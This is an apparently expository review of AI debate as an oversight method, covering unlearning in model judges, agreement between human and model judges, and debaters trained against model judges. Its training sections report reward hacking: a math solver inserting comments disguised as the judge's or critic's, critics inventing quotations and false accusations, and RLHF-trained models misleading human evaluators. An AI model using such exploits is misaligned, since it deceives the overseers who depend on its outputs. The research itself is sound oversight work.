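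A debate transcript is full of related names and facts, which can remind a judge model of what it has unlearned. If the judge had unlearned how long Venus takes to rotate, debater B might mention radar and the planet's thick clouds and bring back the figure of 243 days before anyone had given it. The judge would then reach the right verdict from words that would tell a layperson nothing decisive. Like feigned ignorance, such reminders could also make debate look better than consultancy.

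An experimenter could test the conjecture with debates in which both sides mention related facts but neither states the decisive one. Two similar models would judge the same debates, one that had the knowledge removed by unlearning and one that never had it. If only the first became more accurate, the arguments probably revived the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

### A checklist for verifying ignorance

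The experimenter should run these checks on the final version of any judge that is supposed to lack some knowledge.

1. Measure the judge's unaided accuracy on several hundred questions, both with the full question and with the options alone. Compare the first result with that of laypeople as well as with chance, because some questions mislead people and others are easy to guess.

2. Reword the questions and ask some of them without answer options. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with paraphrases of the questions used in training. A judge that fails on the original wording but succeeds on a paraphrase still has the knowledge.

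3. Ask about related facts. A judge that can't say how long Venus takes to turn may still know that this is longer than the planet's year of 225 days, which would help it decide the debate. It should also still know what most laypeople know, such as that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun.

4. Supply the missing fact in the prompt, and in other trials supply a false one. The judge should be able to use the true fact, but it shouldn't accept every statement it reads.

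5. Train a copy of the judge on the missing material and measure how quickly it learns, then do the same with a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the judge learns much faster, the knowledge was probably still there. When no such model exists, the experimenter can invent facts of similar difficulty and see whether the judge learns the supposedly missing ones faster than the invented ones.

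## Do human judges and model judges lead to the same conclusions?

A model judge can pass every check for ignorance and still give different verdicts from a person who doesn't know the answer. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to conclude. Human and model judges can agree at four levels:

1. They give the same verdict on each question.
2. They have the same accuracy.
3. They rank protocols in the same order, for example with debate ahead of consultancy.
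4. Their accuracy changes in the same way as the debaters grow stronger.

A researcher who only wants to choose between two protocols needs model judges to rank them in the same order as human judges do. Estimating how many mistakes an overseer would let through requires model judges to be as accurate as human judges. A developer who uses the verdicts to train a model needs both kinds of judge to reach the same verdict in each case. Anyone planning to oversee future systems needs to know how judges respond to stronger debaters.

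Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. Suppose people and a model judge the same 100 debates on two-option questions, and each gets 70 right. If they never make a mistake on the same question, they give the same verdict on only 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of matching verdicts is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two accuracies. Here that is 58%.

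A model that gives the same verdict as people 95% of the time can still rank two similar protocols in the opposite order. For example, people might score 72% with debate and 70% with consultancy, while the model scores 69% and 73%. A model can also be much less accurate than people and still produce the same ranking, as when people score 90% and 80% and the model scores 65% and 55%. And even if a model matches people closely with today's debaters, a stronger debater might fool the model but not people.

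### The same questions judged by people and models

The closest comparison comes from Khan and colleagues, who had people and models judge the same 47 questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers given 45 seconds had not. Judges chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting, and were told to trust only quotations that a program had matched to the story.

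Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform for annotators, and kept 21 of them after a training and test phase. They chose those who agreed most with the other judges and explained their verdicts best, because they did not want to select people using the answer key. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the final experiment. They were probably more careful and more alike than most laypeople.

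| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People and GPT-4-Turbo rank the protocols in the same order. Debate significantly outperformed consultancy for people, whether they only read a finished transcript or could also ask questions. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate also beat consultancy with each of the four models that Khan and colleagues tried as judges.

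People were 12 points more accurate than the model both unaided and with debate, and 24 points more accurate with consultancy. Debate added 28 points to the unaided baseline for both, but consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. Using only the model's results would therefore overstate debate's lead over consultancy for people, giving 22 points instead of 10. The gains over the unaided baseline are less certain for people, because Khan and colleagues measured that baseline in a separate experiment with only 24 questions.

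These accuracies also don't determine how often the human and model verdicts matched. A person who is right in 88% of debates and a model that is right in 76% could agree in anywhere from 64% to 88% of them.

People and models seem to have relied on the same kind of evidence. Of the 16 people who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue.

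Human and model judges responded differently to changes in the debate format. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, but model judges became less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds, whereas 44% of the people surveyed would have liked more than three. That preference doesn't show whether extra rounds would have made them more accurate.

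### Length, position and confidence

Khan and colleagues found several biases in their model judges. Debaters won more often when they wrote longer arguments. Verdicts sometimes changed when the two answers swapped places, most often with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. To limit the first two biases, Khan and colleagues capped the length of arguments and ran every model judgement twice, once with the answers in each order.

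Model judges were also overconfident, while people were underconfident. This matters for any protocol that refers doubtful cases to someone else. When Khan and colleagues dropped the verdicts in which people were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of those. Dropping GPT-4-Turbo's less confident verdicts helped less, especially in consultancy, where it was often confident and wrong. But in the COVID-19 experiment described below, human judges were overconfident in both debate and consultancy.

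Combining several verdicts on a question also worked better with people than with a model. When Khan and colleagues combined people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and accuracy with consultancy improved too. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by about 4 points with debate and lowered it by up to half a point with consultancy. Repeated verdicts from one model probably share most of their mistakes, so a researcher who tested panels of judges with copies of one model would tend to underestimate how accurate a panel of people can be.

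### When debaters become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and another model, which can't see the story, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. In the experiment with people, N was 16. For a tournament between 20 debaters, they combined different values of N with different models, and sometimes had a model criticise each argument so the debater could revise it. They then gave each debater an Elo rating.

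More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Selecting for persuasiveness made debaters better at defending either answer, but it helped more when they had the right one. In consultancy, it helped more when consultants were defending the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive.

This pattern might depend on GPT-4-Turbo, which both picked the arguments and judged the debates. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the same debates to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, neither of which had helped pick the arguments. Both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but their accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the arguments for GPT-4-Turbo to judge, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker.

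There is less evidence from people. In a further experiment with 32 questions and 519 verdicts, people judged debates by two weaker kinds of debater, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo's debates, which fits the pattern for model judges. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, which model judges had rated 139 Elo points apart, even though the gap of only 62 points between the Claude and GPT-4-Turbo debaters did make a difference. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that "humans and LLMs differ in what they are persuaded by".

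Selecting better arguments from GPT-4 models also had no clear effect on people. Over eight experiments, their accuracy in debates they could only read stayed between 86% and 92%, with debaters ranging from GPT-4 without selection to GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments. The questions changed each time, which could have hidden a small improvement, and people's accuracy may also have been too high to improve much. Human and model judges therefore responded in the same direction to a large change in the debaters, but these experiments can't show whether they respond equally strongly.

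### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares human and model judges on claims that people already have opinions about. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. It could cite scientific sources, and judges could question it over three rounds.

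People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference between the two groups' leads was not significant either (p = 0.13), so this is weak evidence that debate helps people with mainstream beliefs more.

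Debate also beat consultancy with every kind of model judge. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 70.7%, almost the same as human judges. The size of debate's lead over consultancy varied more, and with Qwen2.5-7B it was 19 percentage points, nearly twice as large as with human judges.

GPT-4o and people were similarly accurate but often reached different verdicts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, then by the formula above they would have agreed 58% of the time in debate. They actually agreed 67.9% of the time, about a quarter of the way from 58% to perfect agreement. In consultancy, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people only 52.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. A researcher could therefore have used GPT-4o to learn that debate beats consultancy, but not to predict which consultants people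 would believe.

Giving GPT-4o personas built from the participants made it more accurate than people at judging debates, but did not make its verdicts any more like theirs. Its accuracy rose almost as much when the debaters did not know the persona. The researchers think the higher accuracy suggests that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But it is a drawback in a substitute for human judges, because it moved the model's accuracy about eight points away from people's.

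They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Those results can show whether the advantage of debate extends to another subject for model judges, but not for human judges.

### How much do people agree with one another?

Two people who judge the same debate may also disagree, so a model that matches people 68% of the time could be as good a predictor as another person. Testing this requires several people's verdicts on the same material. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used such data for 631 speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for one side. IBM had collected these ratings to evaluate Project Debater, a system that debates people.

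Sternlicht and colleagues replaced one rater in each pair of human raters with a model and measured how agreement changed. The best of the 23 models they tested agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better.

The stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did on average, but tended to give lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 points, as people did, but gave those by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A judge like this would exaggerate the difference between good and bad debaters but still put them in the right order. Llama-3.1-8B matched individual raters better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, apparently because its scores were distributed more like people's, but it ranked the speeches less like people did.

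The models whose rankings of the speeches best matched people's then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches. A model judge that agrees with people about weaker speakers might not agree with them about much stronger ones, which is where researchers would most like to rely on it.

Other studies of quality and preference also find considerable agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares a model's judgments of argument quality on one topic with those of 288 people. The model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, and in 84.1% of comparisons it matched the group at least as well as a person left out of the group did. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models agreed with people's preferences between answers more than 80% of the time. But a well-made argument can support a wrong answer,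 so two judges who agree on which speech is better might still disagree on whether to believe it.

### Do the same arguments change their minds?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied belief more directly, using Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion with their reasons and mark any reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They then told eight models to answer as the person who wrote each post and decide whether each reply had changed that person's view.

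Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would match the authors 50% of the time. The models matched them between 54% and 59% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many replies, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors, so even when several models agree, they may be wrong about what persuades people.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words missing from the original post, which Chen and colleagues treat as a measure of new content, while replies that stayed close to the post were more persuasive to models. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on models. If debate judges differ in the same way, an honest debater who introduces a new consideration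 would do worse with a model judge than with human judges.

Agreement may be low partly because it is hard to predict how one particular stranger will react. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to predict the posters' reactions, and people might have done little better than the models. The forum's questions also have no answer key, so the results show whether models react like people, but not whether either is right to be persuaded.

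### Training a model to judge as people do

Researchers could try to reduce these differences by training a model on human verdicts. Khan and colleagues made an early attempt, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model's accuracy rose to about that of Claude 2.1 when they trained it to give the correct answer, but fell when they trained it to imitate the reasoning that human judges had written. They suspect that learning to copy people's reasoning interfered with learning to weigh the arguments.

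They were trying to make the judge more accurate, not to make it judge more like a person. A judge trained on correct answers learns to avoid the mistakes people make, but a good substitute for a human judge would make those mistakes too, because a protocol's weaknesses lie in the debates that people judge incorrectly.

The same conflict appears in work on models that grade other models' answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares six judges trained on preference data with the models they came from. Most became more consistent, but the JudgeLRM models got worse, which the researchers attribute to biases in the training data, including human ones. Those biases are a defect in a grader, but a model meant to predict human verdicts would need to learn the human ones, provided that future overseers share them.

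Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) report in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the company was working on training model judges "to be better proxies of human judges". Its experiments with weak model judges had been disappointing, and there was little sign that stronger debaters made these judges much more accurate. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good to the team, so it blamed the judges. The team planned to train the debaters next and see whether the results improved.

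Their explanation assumes that people would have judged the same debates better. This is plausible, since people scored 12 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo when judging Khan and colleagues' debates. But those debates were about stories that the judges could not read, and the assumption is untested for mathematics or science.

Little has been published since on how well such training works. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that most of the team's oversight effort was going into debate experiments it had not yet published. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), published the following month, describes debaters trained against a fixed, weaker model judge. There seems to be no published test of whether a judge trained on some people's debate verdicts can predict other people's verdicts on new debates.

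### Can model judges be trusted to rank protocols?

Much of the case for trusting their rankings rests on results. In both the hidden-story and the COVID-19 experiments, debate beat consultancy for people and for every model judge, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4-Turbo. A ranking is also easier to get right than an accuracy. If a model is less accurate than people by the same amount under every protocol, the order stays the same. More generally, let *s* be the model's accuracy minus people's under a given protocol. Then

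model's lead for debate = people's lead for debate + (*s* in debate − *s* in consultancy)

The model gets the order right unless the difference in brackets is large enough to cancel or reverse people's lead.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, *s* was −12 points in debate and −24 in consultancy, a difference of 12 points in debate's favour. If people had done equally well with both protocols, a difference of that size would have given debate a 12-point lead with model judges. Researchers can therefore have some confidence in a model's ranking of protocols when the lead is large, but much less when it is a few points.

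Consultancy is also easy to beat, so agreement that debate is better is only weak evidence that people and models would agree on closer alternatives, such as how much information to show the judge. Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which people checked facts with help from AI. Showing them evidence the AI had found helped a lot, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. A model judge might be more accurate with the reasoning and confidence included.

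Carro and colleagues provide the main evidence against trusting model judges. The table shows accuracy before and after each protocol in their experiment on little-known scientific developments.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with implanted beliefs (half true, half false) | 51.5% → 48.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

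In all three rows, final accuracy was slightly or clearly higher with debate than with consultancy. But only the human judges were more accurate after a debate than before it. A researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that the judge should answer alone. Whether a protocol improves on that is also part of the ranking, and arguably the most important part.

Defenders of model judges can object that this test was unfair because Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so its accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges benefited. The human result is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, and with groups of that size, a 9-point difference in final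 accuracy would arise by chance about one time in four.

If, as this reply implies, model judges' rankings hold only when the judge lacks the same information as people, researchers can rely on them for hidden texts but not for subjects on which the model is well informed. Implanting false beliefs did not solve the problem. With a false belief in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13% accuracy, far below chance, and still gained nothing from debate.

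Another objection is that people and models find different arguments convincing. Debaters chosen for their success with a model might use arguments that work badly on people, or that mislead people in ways that tests with the model would not reveal. Khan and colleagues' experiment offers some reassurance. A model picked the most convincing of 16 versions of each argument, and people who read the selected versions were still right 88% of the time. But picking from 16 drafts can only favour arguments that the debater would have written anyway, while training can teach it to write new ones.

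## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a model judge?

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters were language models told to argue for an answer but not trained to win. Training is a harder test because the judge's verdict becomes the debater's reward. The developer runs thousands of debates and adjusts the debater's weights to make winning arguments more likely. If the judge overrates long arguments, a trained debater can learn to write them every time, while an untrained debater benefits only when it happens to write one.

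Elasky and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and writing like their own. A debater controls the length and style of its arguments, so it can learn to exploit the last two biases. Model judges can also agree too readily. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that their GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time before they had trained either model, although the consultant was right only half the time.

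### How the verdict becomes a reward

Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to answer A after reading the arguments. In a typical set-up, the rewards in debate are

debater A: *p*

debater B: 1 − *p*

In consultancy, a consultant assigned to answer A also receives *p* as its reward, but nobody is rewarded when *p* is low. Neither reward depends directly on which answer is correct, so correctness affects the reward only if true answers are easier to defend.

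An opponent could help by cancelling the effect of an exploit. Suppose an exploit multiplies the judge's odds by 4 in favour of whoever uses it, and without it the judge would be 25% confident in a wrong answer (odds of 1 to 3). A consultant who uses the exploit raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57% confidence. In a debate, both sides can learn the exploit. If both use it, the two factors of 4 cancel and the judge's confidence returns to 25%.

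An opponent can also expose an exploit. In the debate about the pilot, debater A might keep repeating that the fuel was obviously low, and debater B could point out that A has quoted only one line about it.

These defences can fail. An exploit's effects don't cancel out if it helps one side more, which is likely when one debater always defends a solution and the other always attacks it. Exposing an exploit only helps if the opponent notices it and has a turn to reply, and the judge acts on the warning. A judge that favours long arguments may keep favouring them after the opponent points out the padding. The opponent then gains more by writing at length too than by objecting.

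### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Its reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others.

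The debaters became better at winning, and the accuracy of the judge, which was also trained, rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The arguments therefore added about 6 points of accuracy before the judge was trained and nearly 11 points afterward. However, more persuasive debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge.

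Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, which separates the two effects. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues to make it less agreeable and its confidence more realistic. The debaters, which could read the story, were copies of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model.

A debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and compared the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that led to the higher average.

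This training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained version debated than when two copies of the original did. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of verdicts in their favour from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested what the judge gained from hearing both sides. The table shows the judge's average accuracy over the stages of training.

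| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate transcripts, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little, since verdicts were just as accurate after one-turn debates. This result is evidence against the idea that the opponent protected the judge by exposing exploits.

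The opponent may instead have mattered during training, because a debater who makes unsupported claims looks worse beside one who quotes the story. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the original version did. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first.

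GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, served as a second judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge that had rewarded them, which is called overfitting to a judge. The comparison is limited because both judges came from OpenAI, and because a correlation shows that they ranked the versions alike but not that the gains were equally large.

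### Training against a weaker judge in mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model's feedback replaces human feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. In debate, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic that attacked it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

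When the solver was trained without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. It learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

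The benefit depended on limiting the critic's length. In early trials without a limit, critics wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless experimenters restrict them in some way like this. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because attacking brought higher rewards.

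A weaker judge was easier to exploit. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning at length, critics often won by inventing quotations or making false accusations. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. So the number of rounds may matter once debaters have learned to make false claims, even though it made little difference in most experiments with untrained debaters.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Critics learned to exploit the model judge in both experiments, but the results differ on whether debate reduces reward hacking overall.

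Radhakrishnan, Arnesen and colleagues, and the DeepMind team did not have people judge the trained debaters, so evidence about human judges has to come from related kinds of training.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on whether training against small models carries over to people. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. In each round, they first used an answer key to train the checker to score right solutions above wrong ones, then trained the writer in two roles. The helpful writer earned the highest rewards for right solutions that convinced the checker, and the sneaky writer earned them for wrong solutions that convinced it. Both writers' solutions were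 then used to train the next checker.

The researchers then recruited 75 contractors to judge the helpful writer's solutions, gave them 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 verdicts. As training went on, people judged the solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training didn't use their verdicts. By the end, the writer solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check. Training only for correct answers made the writer even more accurate, but people found its solutions much harder to check.

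The evidence about the sneaky writer is weaker. In a pilot, ten people became less accurate at judging its solutions from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline. If the result is real, wrong solutions that are harder for a small model to catch are also harder for people to catch.

The benefit to people may have depended on the answer key. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the writer only for convincing the checker, as in consultancy, people in the same flawed pilot judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. A result with one small model may also not hold for another, because the size of the checker mattered. Training became unstable with a checker ten times smaller than usual, and a checker as large as the writer did not become harder to fool.

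The contractors could probably have solved most of these problems with more time, so they were short of time but had little or no knowledge gap. Each step was also simple arithmetic, which a person and a small model can check in much the same way. In a debate about a story the judge can't read, an argument can be clear and still leave out the decisive quotation. The experiment doesn't show whether training against a small model would make such omissions easier for people to notice.

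### When training misleads people

Exploits can also carry over from an automatic judge to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs. The story rewards came from models trained to predict human judgements. The programming reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

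People then had three minutes to judge each answer to a story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
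| Stories | Model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The two easiest tests were a good substitute for human evaluators by the usual standard. Their results correlated with a person's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. But the tests, like the people, relied on simple checks, so rewards based on the tests could teach a model to exploit that weakness.

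*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The model being trained could therefore still learn to be persuasive but had little chance to learn to be right.

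When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the cuts and changed only the model, but accuracy then stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited by design, because human evaluators have limited information too.

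The figures therefore can't show how often ordinary training would mislead people, but they suggest a danger in using a judge with a knowledge gap to give rewards. The reward models had no access to the stories, and training against them produced arguments that fooled people who did have access.

### Checking with a held-out judge

A held-out judge is a model whose verdicts never serve as rewards. Comparing it with the training judge can reveal overfitting. Suppose an experimenter saves three versions of a debater during training and has each one debate the original version 400 times. The opponent has to stay the same, because two copies of one debater will each win about half the time however much they have learned. These are invented win rates:

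| Version | With the training judge | With the held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 62% | 60% |
| Middle | 72% | 61% |
| Late | 80% | 60% |

The early version gained 12 points with the training judge and 10 with the held-out judge, so most of what it had learned worked on both. The late version gained another 18 points with the training judge and none with the held-out judge, so what the debater learned after the early version seems to work only on the training judge. With 400 debates, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the small changes in the last column are too small to be meaningful.

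Alternatively, the held-out judge may be too weak to recognise a better argument. The experimenter can test this by giving it pairs of arguments that clearly differ in quality.

The win rate can rise with both judges even if the arguments haven't improved. If both judges favour length, for example, padding might raise it. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and Kim and colleagues found that they often share wrong answers. With an answer key, the experimenter can check whether the judges have become more accurate as the win rate rose. If neither has, the debaters have become more persuasive without becoming more informative. Without an answer key, the experimenter can't tell whether the arguments improved or the debaters exploited a flaw that the judges share.

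### Panels, retraining and human checks

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose an exploit fools each of three judges in 20% of debates. If their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two of them in about 10% of debates. If they all make the same mistakes, it fools all three in 20%, and the panel is no better than one judge.

When a debater trains against a panel of judges, an exploit that works on only one judge no longer wins. Training therefore favors exploits that work on most of the panel, which are also the most likely to work on a held-out model.

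Judges who discuss a case can also talk one another out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues studied panels in which a minority of judges disagreed with the rest. When all the judges were copies of one model, the minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though they had been more confident when they were right. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. The debaters weren't trained against these panels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a diverse panel would resist exploits.

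Retraining the judge on the debaters' latest tactics can make it harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their checkers by training new writers to deceive them, and in later rounds the attacks generally took longer to succeed. But this retraining requires known correct answers, and the judge may learn to reject a style of writing without finding any mistakes. In early rounds, a very small model could use superficial features to tell the helpful writer's solutions from the sneaky writer's almost perfectly, and a checker could use the same features.

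Retraining can also make the judge a worse substitute for people, who may still fall for the exploits it has learned to resist.

People can check the trained debaters themselves, but a quick look may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, because some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. A developer who read a few of these programs could easily conclude that the model had improved.

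A human check needs questions with known answers and should measure how often people accept the debater's wrong answers before and after its training. Asking people only whether the arguments have become more convincing would reward the exploits the check is meant to find.

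## How can a small human sample check a result obtained with model judges?

Suppose a team has used a model judge to compare debate with consultancy on thousands of questions, and can collect a few hundred verdicts from people. Counting how often people and the model agree won't show which protocol works better for people, even if the rate is high. For example, they might agree on 85 of 100 questions under each protocol, which would leave open whether people judge better with debate or consultancy.

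| Protocol | Both right | Only people right | Only the model right | Both wrong | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 68 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 80% | 71% |
| Consultancy | 66 | 4 | 11 | 19 | 70% | 77% |

People are 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while the model is 6 points more accurate with consultancy. When people and the model disagree, people are usually right in debate and the model is usually right in consultancy. If they agree on a share *g* of questions under each protocol, debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy can differ between them by up to 2(1 − *g*), or 30 points at 85% agreement. Researchers therefore need to use the human sample to measure the difference in people's accuracy between the two protocols.

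### How many human verdicts does a comparison take?

If people's true accuracies under the two protocols are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of verdicts needed under each protocol is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The terms in square brackets are the variances of single verdicts, which measure how much luck affects the result. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which an experiment on two equally good protocols will show a false difference one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means the experiment will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

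Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 verdicts per protocol. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The team should plan for the smallest difference that would change its decision, which *Sample Size Justification* calls the smallest effect size of interest. With 290 verdicts per protocol, the margin of error on debate's lead is about 7 points either way. That is usually enough to show that debate is ahead when its true lead is 10 points, but not enough to check a model judge's estimate of the lead to within a few points.

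The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. Verdicts by the same person are not, because some people judge better than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between judges. At an average accuracy of 75%, an ICC of 0.05 means that judges' own accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If each judge gives *m* verdicts, all under one protocol, the team has to multiply the number of verdicts by

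1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 29 verdicts per judge and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4. Ten judges could supply 290 verdicts per protocol, but the team now needs about 700, which takes 24 judges. Telling 80% from 75% would take about 2,600 verdicts per protocol. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid in their main experiment, the verdicts for both protocols would cost about $92,000.

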